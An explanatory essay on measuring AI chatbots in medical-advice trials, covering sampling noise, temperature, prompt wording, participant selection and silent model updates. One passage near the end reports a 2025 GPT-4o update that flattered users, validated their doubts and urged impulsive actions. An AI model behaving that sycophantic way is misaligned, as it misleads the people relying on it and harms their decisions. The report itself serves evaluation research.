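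For example, suppose two chatbots are each tested on a large group of people who need to see a doctor today. The first gives the right advice to 60% of these people every time they ask and never gives it to the other 40%. The second has a 60% chance of giving the right advice to any person on any run. If people follow the advice, about 60% choose correctly in both trials, and the variance of a single outcome is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both. The trial formula √(p(1 − p)/n) uses only that total, so the standard error is the same whether the variation comes from the people or from the replies. The standard error of two percentage points calculated earlier for each group in the trial by Bean and colleagues therefore needs no correction for random variation in the replies.

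By the same arithmetic, a trial with one conversation per person cannot distinguish these two chatbots. The difference matters to patients because asking again is useful only with the chatbot whose answers vary. Researchers can find out which kind they have by saving participants' messages and running each one many times, which costs little and requires no further recruitment.

### When a whole group reads the same output

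A large trial can misjudge a model if many participants receive the same output. For example, a hospital might ask a model to write a leaflet on preparing for surgery and give it to 500 patients, while another 500 get the usual leaflet. The trial has 1,000 participants but tests only one output from the model. If that leaflet is clearer than the model's usual output, the model will look better than it is, and recruiting more patients will not reveal the problem.

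Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome among people who read the same leaflet, and τ the standard deviation of the average effect from one generated leaflet to another. With n participants in two equal arms and m independently generated leaflets, shared out equally and at random in the treatment arm,

SE² = 4σ²/n + τ²/m

With σ = 1, n = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, leaflets differ from each other a tenth as much as patients do, and the standard error is 0.118 with one leaflet, 0.071 with ten and 0.064 with a hundred. Keeping one leaflet and recruiting 10,000 patients lowers it only to 0.102, because τ²/m stays at 0.01 however large n becomes. With n at 1,000, giving 500 patients a different leaflet each lowers it to 0.063, nearly what the formula gives with τ = 0. This corresponds to generating a fresh reply for each participant, where sampling variance becomes part of the ordinary variation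 between participants.

An analyst who ignores τ will report a standard error of 0.063 for the trial with one leaflet, instead of the true 0.118. If the model's leaflets were on average as good as the usual one, this analysis would still find a significant difference about 29% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The analyst can't detect the error from the trial's data, because estimating how much leaflets vary requires more than one leaflet.

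In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experimenter might show that people recognise twenty particular nouns faster than twenty particular verbs, and conclude that people recognise nouns faster than verbs. The statistics account for the sampling of people but not the sampling of words. Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that the results carry over to new participants only if researchers use exactly the same stimuli again. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases false positives were at least ten times as common as intended. Haase and colleagues say that researchers who judge a prompt by one generated answer make a similar mistake.

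Biologists who play recorded calls to animals face the same problem. According to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a study that tests 40 animals with two recordings, each meant to represent a type of call, supports conclusions about those two recordings only. The book recommends using a different recording for each trial where possible, but acknowledges that this can be impractical because very few recordings exist of some sounds, such as leopard growls. Generated text is easier to vary, since a hundred leaflets cost little more to produce than one.

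One objection is that a hospital would never hand out a hundred unchecked leaflets, because staff would generate a few, choose the best, correct it and print it. If the hospital intends to use only that leaflet, the treatment is one output, in the terms of the previous section. The trial has then tested the right thing, and τ is irrelevant. But the trial has a sample of only one if the hospital concludes from it that the model writes good leaflets and has it write one for every operation, or if another hospital generates its own. If staff always choose and edit, the unit to repeat is the whole procedure, with several members of staff each producing a leaflet.

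When a study uses several leaflets, researchers also have to record who read which, and treat both leaflets and participants as sources of random variation in the analysis. If each participant reads several leaflets, the model needs crossed random effects for participants and leaflets. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that a popular shortcut, analysing the data once by participant and once by stimulus, does not keep false positives at the intended rate.

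### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling variance unless the product will also run at zero, because the change alters the system under test and can convert sampling noise into question noise. For example, if a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. The variance between questions, Var(pᵢ), triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, but repeated runs could reduce it to 1/12 at a temperature of 1 and can't reduce it at zero. The change can also shift the average score. If the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1, average accuracy rises from 67% to 75% at zero, so a developer who tests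 at zero and sells the product to run at 1 will overstate how well it works.

Outputs can differ between runs even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

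A language model calculates the probability of each token by adding up many numbers. To save time, the server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which can change the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same message from a patient can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one is more likely, and every later token then depends on that choice.

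Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the fix.

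LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode based on this work in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can use it, but those who rely on a supplier's API generally can't control how the supplier batches requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors can also alter the responses, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

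For the advice chatbot, this kind of variation is probably minor in most conversations. If "today" has a probability of 60% and "soon" 30%, no rounding error will reverse them. Rounding error could matter when two levels of care have almost equal probabilities.

### A simulation with emergency cases

Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, measured how temperature affects a model's diagnoses. They took four cases from a training course for emergency doctors: myxedema coma (a life-threatening result of an underactive thyroid), ascending cholangitis (an infection of the bile ducts), carbon monoxide poisoning and cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection around the brain). They submitted each case to one snapshot of GPT-4o 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, both with and without physical examination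 findings, for 10,000 runs in all. Each time, the model had to list exactly three diagnoses, most likely first.

When given the examination findings, the model put the correct diagnosis first in every run at a temperature of 0 and in 89.4% of runs at a temperature of 1. The 89.4% is an average, and the rate varied widely between cases.

| Correct diagnosis listed first | With examination, temperature 0 | With examination, temperature 1 | Without examination, temperature 0 | Without examination, temperature 1 |
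|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myxedema coma | 100% | 98.4% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Ascending cholangitis | 100% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cryptococcal meningitis | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 82.8% |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that low temperatures are preferable where doctors need accurate and repeatable answers. Their results with the examination findings support this, but their results without the findings show that a repeatable answer may be wrong. At a temperature of zero, the model missed cholangitis in all 250 runs, never listing it among the three possibilities. The system would have scored perfectly on a test of consistency alone. For myxedema coma without the examination findings, the model's leading diagnosis was wrong in every run at a temperature of zero but right in 9.2% of runs at a temperature of 1.

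The outputs also varied at a temperature of zero. If every run had produced the same list, each case would have had three distinct diagnoses across its 250 runs. With the examination findings, the average was 4.5, and only myxedema coma had exactly three. At a temperature of 1, the average was 26.25.

Applying the formula for question noise and sampling noise to the 89.4% gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points from sampling noise, with 250 runs per case, and roughly 7 points from question noise, because the four cases differ so much from each other. Four cases are too few to estimate even the question noise reliably. The researchers chose many runs over many cases, which was sensible for studying variation between runs, but their figures are weak evidence of how often GPT-4o would be right in an emergency department.

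*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites this simulation and points out that CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for trials of AI, has no item for settings such as temperature.

### Average benefit and rare harm

A trial's main result is an average, which can hide rare, dangerous replies. Suppose the advice chatbot raises the share of people who choose the right level of care by five percentage points but, in one conversation in a thousand, tells someone with bleeding around the brain to rest at home. Those conversations lower the average by at most 0.1 points. With two groups of 600, the standard error of the difference was 2.9 points, so the trial could not detect an effect that small in its main result. Researchers have to look for dangerous replies separately and count them.

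A test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In a service that handles a million conversations a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand dangerous replies a year. In general, the upper limit is about 3/n, so a trial in which 600 people use the chatbot without incident is compatible with a failure rate of 0.5%. Jarrett and colleagues, using a slightly different method, give a 95% interval of 98.5% to 100% for the model's success rate on cases it got right 250 times out of 250.

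These limits assume that the runs are independent draws from the conversations the product will have. Three thousand runs of one message place a limit on the failure rate for that message only, and if the system repeats itself exactly, they provide no more information than a single run. For rare harms, as for benchmark scores, testing new messages is more informative than rerunning old ones. If testers run 30 messages 100 times each, and 2% of patients' messages always trigger a dangerous reply, there is a 55% chance that the 30 include none of those messages. The testers would then report no failures in 3,000 runs of a system that fails in one conversation out of fifty.

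One measure of repeated success is the share of questions that a system gets right on all k runs. On average this equals E[pᵢᵏ], where pᵢ is the system's chance of getting question i right. For k = 2, it equals the square of the mean accuracy plus Var(pᵢ), so it reflects how unevenly failures are spread over the questions, which the mean does not. For example, a chatbot with an 80% chance on every question has the same mean accuracy as one that always gets 80% of questions right and always fails the rest. Over ten runs, the first chatbot would on average get only about 11% of questions right every time, while the second would get 80%.

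In the emergency simulation at a temperature of 1, with examination findings, the correct diagnosis ranked first in a mean of 89.4% of runs, but the chance of it ranking first in all of ten runs was about 55%. For cholangitis that chance was 3%, so if ten doctors each entered the case once, at least one would almost certainly see a wrong diagnosis at the top of the list.

The right measure depends on how people use the product. The mean is enough to estimate the average benefit to patients who each ask once. Success on every run matters more when a patient relies on the chatbot week after week and one bad answer could do serious harm. Success on at least one of many runs is suitable when something can reliably pick out the correct answer. Wang discusses the example of a proof checker in mathematics. A patient choosing between "today" and "soon" has no such checker. A developer could instead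 run the model several times and show the most common answer. This would almost always be right for cholangitis when the examination findings are included, since the model then puts it first in 70% of runs. It would not help without those findings, because the model never named cholangitis.

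## Variation from prompts and from the people who write them

One patient types "my head is killing me" and another types "I have a severe headache". Sending a chatbot the first message a hundred times shows how much its answers to that message vary, but not how they would change with the second wording. Wording is a separate source of error, and researchers can measure it with a method psychologists devised for exams.

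Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out this method, generalizability theory, in 1972. A student's essay mark depends on the student, the examiner and the question. The theory estimates how much each contributes to the variance in marks, then predicts how reliable the marks would be with more examiners or questions. For AI, systems take the place of students and prompts take the place of examiners.

Suppose a health service compares several advice chatbots by giving each the same case in nₚ different wordings and running each wording nᵣ times. The generalizability coefficient is

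G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛₚ/nₚ + σ²ₑ/(nₚnᵣ))

Here σ²ₛ is the variance between the systems' true average scores, σ²ₛₚ measures how much the differences between systems depend on the wording, and σ²ₑ is the variance between repeated runs of one wording on one system. G is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between the systems.

If the three components are 4, 3 and 3, one prompt run once gives a G of 0.40. Running that prompt ten times raises G to 0.55, but more runs cannot raise it above 0.57 because the wording component stays at 3. Ten prompts run once each give 0.87 with the same number of runs, because each new wording is also a new run and so reduces both kinds of error.

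G leaves out the effect of wordings that make a case harder for every system equally, since these don't change the ranking. Such wordings still affect a single system's score, so the error of a claim like "it gets 72% of cases right" includes a further term, σ²ₚ/nₚ.

### How sensitive recent models are

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting choices alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites that result but found much smaller effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three models answered 200 questions in four wordings, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% between wordings. Terms involving the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the overall score, and differences between questions accounted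 for about 80%. The 2.7% applies to a score averaged over four wordings, so prompt wording adds more error when a test uses only one.

Messing also simulated different ways of spending a fixed testing budget. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget first on new questions and then on new wordings.

The experiment by Haase and colleagues, which used 12,000 lists of uses for a plastic bottle, separates small changes in wording from large ones. Of its ten prompts, one was a plain baseline and five used a different strategy, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The other four made minor changes: synonyms, a formatting rule, a new order of information, or typing errors. The variance divided as follows.

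| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For originality, these components give a G of 0.64 for one prompt run once, 0.76 for one prompt run ten times and 0.95 for ten prompts run once. But the minor changes left scores about the same as the baseline, so most of the 36.4% must come from the changes of strategy. On this task, synonyms and typing errors seem to have had little effect on the models, which included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The formatting rule, which banned titles and colons, did make them produce fewer ideas and repeat each other more.

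Changing a prompt can have a small average effect but large effects on individual cases. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 models to rate transcripts of primary school maths lessons, using several prompting techniques. They compared each rating with a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, and split the squared error into its sources. The choice of prompt accounted for 2% of the variation in error, the choice of model for 7%, and the three-way combination of model, prompt and lesson for 14%. Changing the prompt therefore improved a model's ratings of some lessons and worsened its ratings of others, with little effect on average. Similarly, an advice chatbot could get 72% of cases right with either of two prompt wordings and still send many patients to different places depending on the wording.

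Hardy and Kim's 95% interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%. They take this as a sign that prompts occasionally cause large errors. The interval could also be wide because they tested too few prompting techniques to estimate the share precisely.

Messing cites a less reassuring result from BrittleBench, a 2026 study in which changes that preserved the meaning of the input explained nearly half of the variance in performance. Such percentages are hard to compare because each depends on what else the researchers varied. If Haase and colleagues had tested one typical model instead of twelve, prompts would have accounted for about 82% of the variance in originality. For planning a trial, it is more useful to know how many percentage points the prompt changes the outcome by than what share of the variance it explains.

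Wording also matters when a model does the scoring, as it might in a trial that collects thousands of conversations. Messing had three models judge replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, the wording of the judge's instructions for less than 0.5%, and differences between judges in the effect of that wording for another 12.4%. Messing then used comparisons between pairs of chatbot replies to test how often 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts. They did so only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons and more often with 100, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value, as with the single leaflet in the earlier example.

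### Do the variants ask the same thing?

These calculations all assume that the variants ask the same question. If they don't, part of the "prompt variance" comes from the system correctly giving different answers to different questions. Messing therefore requires variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring.

One faulty prompt can greatly inflate the measured effect of wording. Messing wrote a fifth prompt for the MMLU test that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. The models wrote longer answers, and the software cut many of them off at a length limit. Messing excluded this prompt, but including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. A reader who saw only the 70% would conclude that the models were extremely sensitive to wording, although the missing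 instruction and the length limit caused the increase.

For medical messages, researchers could ask doctors who have not seen the chatbot's replies to read each variant and name the right level of care. If the doctors' answers differ between variants, the variants are different cases. Two people in the trial by Bean and colleagues described symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and their messages would probably fail this check, since only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly.

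But real patients omit symptoms, and a set of variants that passes the check does not capture this. Ten careful paraphrases by a researcher show how the system responds to wording when the information stays the same. They are not a sample of what the public would type, and the σ²ₛₚ estimated from them does not include the variation that arises when people forget to mention the stiff neck. To measure that variation, researchers have to collect prompts that people write themselves.

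### Assigned prompts and participants' own messages

The developer's system prompt is part of the configured system, so researchers can randomise it like any other treatment. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in Google's health app for *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. Every participant used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, through the same interface. The control group's chatbot had a minimal system prompt. The other two groups had prompts that led patients through structured preparation for a doctor's appointment, one with standard replies and one with concise replies. Among participants who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% in the structured groups felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of controls. The two structured prompts gave similar results, which is some evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one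 exact wording.

Participants write their messages after randomisation, so what they write may depend on the treatment. For example, a chatbot that asks good questions gets fuller descriptions. The messages also depend on the person, and people who describe symptoms well may make better decisions anyway. Selecting participants by what they wrote can therefore undo the benefit of random assignment.

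Suppose a chatbot has no effect on whether people choose the right level of care. Half the population writes detailed messages, and 60% of them choose correctly. The other half writes vague messages, and 30% of them choose correctly. In a trial, 45% then choose correctly in both the chatbot group and the control group. An analyst who counts only "proper use" keeps just the detailed writers in the chatbot group, compares their 60% with the controls' 45%, and reports a benefit of 15 percentage points. The analyst can't select the matching half of the control group, because the controls never wrote to a chatbot.

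Comparisons between two chatbots have the same problem. Suppose one asks follow-up questions that lead half the vague writers to add detail but don't improve their choices. Among people who wrote detailed messages, 50% choose correctly with this chatbot and 60% with the other. The chatbot that asks questions looks ten points worse, even though neither chatbot improves people's choices.

The study by Tan and colleagues is an example of such selection. They randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 started the study. Leaving out the rest narrows the population but probably doesn't bias the comparison, because the groups differed only in system prompts that participants could not see. The later exclusions are more worrying. The researchers dropped conversations that were empty, were not about health, began outside the intended part of the app, or came from ineligible people. This left 135 of the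 321 people who had started in the control group (42%) and 667 of 1,335 in the structured groups (50%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred trials. The way the chatbot handles a conversation may well affect whether it turns to health, so the remaining participants may differ between the groups. The direction of any bias is unclear. For example, the structured prompts may have kept less motivated people talking, which would make those prompts look worse than they are.

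The survey results come from 460 conversations, about half of those that remained. Three doctors who did not know the study design also rated a sample drawn only from conversations in which the participant had finished the preparation. They found the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of conversations with the structured prompts and 50.6% with the control prompt. Completion rates were similar in the control and structured groups, at about 58%, but the people who finished may still have differed between groups.

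Adjusting statistically for what people wrote causes a related problem. In an exploratory analysis, Tan and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of questions and topics that came up in each conversation. The structured prompts instruct the chatbot to raise such topics, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect it is meant to clarify. Tan and colleagues present the analysis only as a source of hypotheses.

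Researchers who want to know whether clear writers benefit more from a chatbot can ask all participants to describe their symptoms in a short message before randomisation. The controls will then have written a message too, and the treatment cannot have influenced what anyone wrote. Researchers can then compare the chatbot group with the controls among people who wrote detailed messages, which is an ordinary subgroup analysis.

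### Templates, trained users and free use

Researchers can also control the messages participants send. A form could ask for the main symptom, when it began and how bad it is, and then assemble the prompt. This removes most of the variation in wording, and the trial can show that the chatbot helps people when it receives those facts in that order. If the product includes the form, the form is part of the configured system and the result applies directly. If the public will get an empty text box, the result is an estimate of what the chatbot could achieve with the form, which may be much more than it will achieve without it.

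Park and colleagues describe tighter forms of control in laboratory studies. Some researchers generate outputs in advance and show them to every participant, and others have a person play the part of the AI. These methods suit studies of an interface, but a trial that used them would not test how well the chatbot responds to what people type.

If participants are trained to use a chatbot, the treatment being tested is the chatbot plus the training. A health service could rely on the result only if it gave its patients the same training. The training might also help by itself, since someone who has learned to mention when a pain began could describe it better to a telephone nurse. Separating the two effects takes four groups: chatbot and training, chatbot only, training only, and neither. Park and colleagues recommend a short briefing to prepare participants for unpredictable replies, but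 even that becomes part of the treatment if ordinary users won't get it.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Because of their training, medical students know which findings to type in and can judge the model's suggestions. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model can help users with medical training, but not that it would help patients who used it themselves.

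With free use, participants write whatever they like, so the results vary more and depend on who takes part. The sample therefore has to resemble the people who will use the product. The advantage is that the trial estimates the effect of offering the chatbot to the public.

### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, let participants use AI freely. They recruited 1,298 people from an online panel and matched each group to the make-up of the UK adult population. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Most people in the control group used a search engine or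 went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
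| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Whichever chatbot they used, fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition in their final answers, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care.

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario and 69% of the time when they had only what participants told them, a loss of 26 points. At least another 34 points were lost between the chatbot's reply and the participant's answer, so more than half of the total loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

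Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those. One person with gallstone symptoms did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the possible answers. One user seems to have held back information on purpose, to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. The models also made mistakes, and one recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

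The models did less well at choosing the level of care than at naming conditions. Alone, they averaged 56.3%, so participants who copied the model's answer to the full scenario would have beaten the overall rate of 43% by only 13 points. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant. The evidence that the models did well and their users did not is therefore strong for naming conditions but weaker for choosing the level of care, the decision that matters most to patients.

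The trial accounted for its participants more carefully than most. Another 493 people began but did not finish, 392 of whom left during the opening survey, before any treatment. The other 101 dropped out fairly evenly across the groups, 20 to 30 from each, so there is little sign of the selection that is a concern in the Google study. The main analysis compared people by assigned group, regardless of how much they relied on the chatbot.

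A less obvious weakness is that every result rests on the same ten scenarios. Each group saw all ten, so a hard scenario affected every group. But the chatbot's benefit could still differ between scenarios, since it might help with gallstones and mislead people about pneumonia. This is the σ²ₛₚ term again, with scenarios in place of prompts. If the benefit had a standard deviation of ten points across scenarios, using ten of them would contribute a standard error of 3.2 points, slightly more than the 2.9 from the participants.

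Simulated patients could cheaply supply more scenarios and more messages if they behaved like people. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patient chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants. Its results also varied far less than theirs. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, its choice of care was right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. How often it named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

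### Older models, written scenarios and replication

The three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance. A newer model might do better by asking for the missing symptoms and ending with one clear recommendation. More medical knowledge alone would help less, since the models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case. The Google study suggests that the design of the conversation matters, because its groups had the same model but different instructions, although the exclusions weaken that evidence.

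Even without users involved, newer models were no better overall than older ones in *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025), which compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, with ten runs of each. The best model, o1-mini, scored 78%. The reasoning models did improve at recognising when people could look after themselves. The comparison is now out of date, and it cannot show how patients would fare with a model released in 2026.

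The control group's search results would also be different if the trial were repeated today. Few participants in 2024 saw AI summaries at the top of their results, but search engines now often show them. A repeat could therefore find a smaller difference between chatbots and search engines even if chatbots had improved.

Written scenarios could bias the result in either direction. A real patient can answer a follow-up question about where it hurts, while a participant can only look for the answer in the text. But the text also gives participants a plain-language list of symptoms, which someone in pain has to put together alone. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to limit risk to participants, and they suggest more realistic tests once models succeed on these.

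A larger trial of the same kind has taken place in China. Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes members of the public judging common illnesses first without help and then with either DeepSeek or a search engine. Another copy lists an enrolment of 6,360 people between April and July 2025, under the Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The objection about older models would be much weaker if DeepSeek's users did no better than those with a search engine. If they did better, it would be hard to tell whether the model, the scenarios or the Chinese participants were the reason.

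## Unannounced model updates and how to detect them

Outputs vary across repeated runs and reworded prompts even when the system stays the same. Unannounced updates change the system, and researchers may not find out until months later, if ever.

### What can change behind one name

A model's replies depend on more than its weights, the numbers set by training. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) list many other factors. The main kinds appear below, with examples of how each might affect the advice chatbot.

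| What changes | Example | Possible effect on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training to alter the tone or block a new kind of misuse | Any reply may change |
| System prompt | An instruction to keep answers short | Fewer questions about warning signs |
| Default settings | Less computation spent on reasoning | More mistakes in complicated cases |
| Safety filter | Stricter blocking of sensitive topics | No answer to a question about an overdose |
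| Routing | Some requests go to a smaller model at busy times | Worse advice on busy evenings |
| Numerical precision | Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 to save money | Small changes in many replies |
| Serving software and hardware | New processors or a new compiler | Different choices between nearly tied tokens |

Outsiders and staff acting without permission can also cause changes. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

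### Three cases from the suppliers' own accounts

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Participants in a study using ChatGPT that week could have interacted with the old model, the new model, the new model with the changed system prompt, and the old model again.

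OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version's test scores looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A clinical trial with user satisfaction as its primary variable could easily have led to the same mistake. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so at that rate a six-month trial would span two or three.

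In August 2025, Claude's outputs drifted because of faults in the systems around the model file, with no new model involved. In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic had replied that the model file never changed and that the company saw nowhere drift could occur (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the 2025 faults, of which there were three that overlapped. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to a peak of 16% on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected whole conversations. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes removed the most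 likely token from consideration.

Anthropic finished the repairs on 18 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API among the affected services, so researchers who used the API instead of the consumer app were also exposed. The company's own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Such faults are also hard to find when they affect a small share of requests. If misrouted requests were answered correctly 45% of the time instead of 90%, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 7 points with 16%.

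The third case dates from spring 2026 and concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of replies, and removed it four days later when a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. Someone who used Opus 4.6 with default settings would have encountered five configurations in seven weeks. The API was unaffected, so the same model behaved differently depending on how people accessed it.

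Whether these changes were silent is partly a matter of opinion. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic made the cut in reasoning quietly, while a spokesperson said the company had listed it in the changelog. Anthropic also explained it in a message inside the product. In practice, a trial needs someone on the research team to learn of a change in time to record its date.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

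Much of the interest in this subject goes back to Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version of the study, they asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

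Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot "composite". A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on primes and 100% on composites without doing any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires in its long initial training, from behaviour, which suppliers regularly alter with cheaper fine-tuning. They saw evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but none that the model had lost a capability.

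In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but this time the March snapshot classified most primes and most composites correctly. This differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's result, probably because they left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. The March snapshot could apparently recognise easy composites but not hard ones. The June snapshot called nearly everything composite. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

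The programming results separate behaviour from ability more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June snapshot added formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March programs. GPT-4 had therefore improved at programming, even though its output had become harder to use in software that expected plain code.

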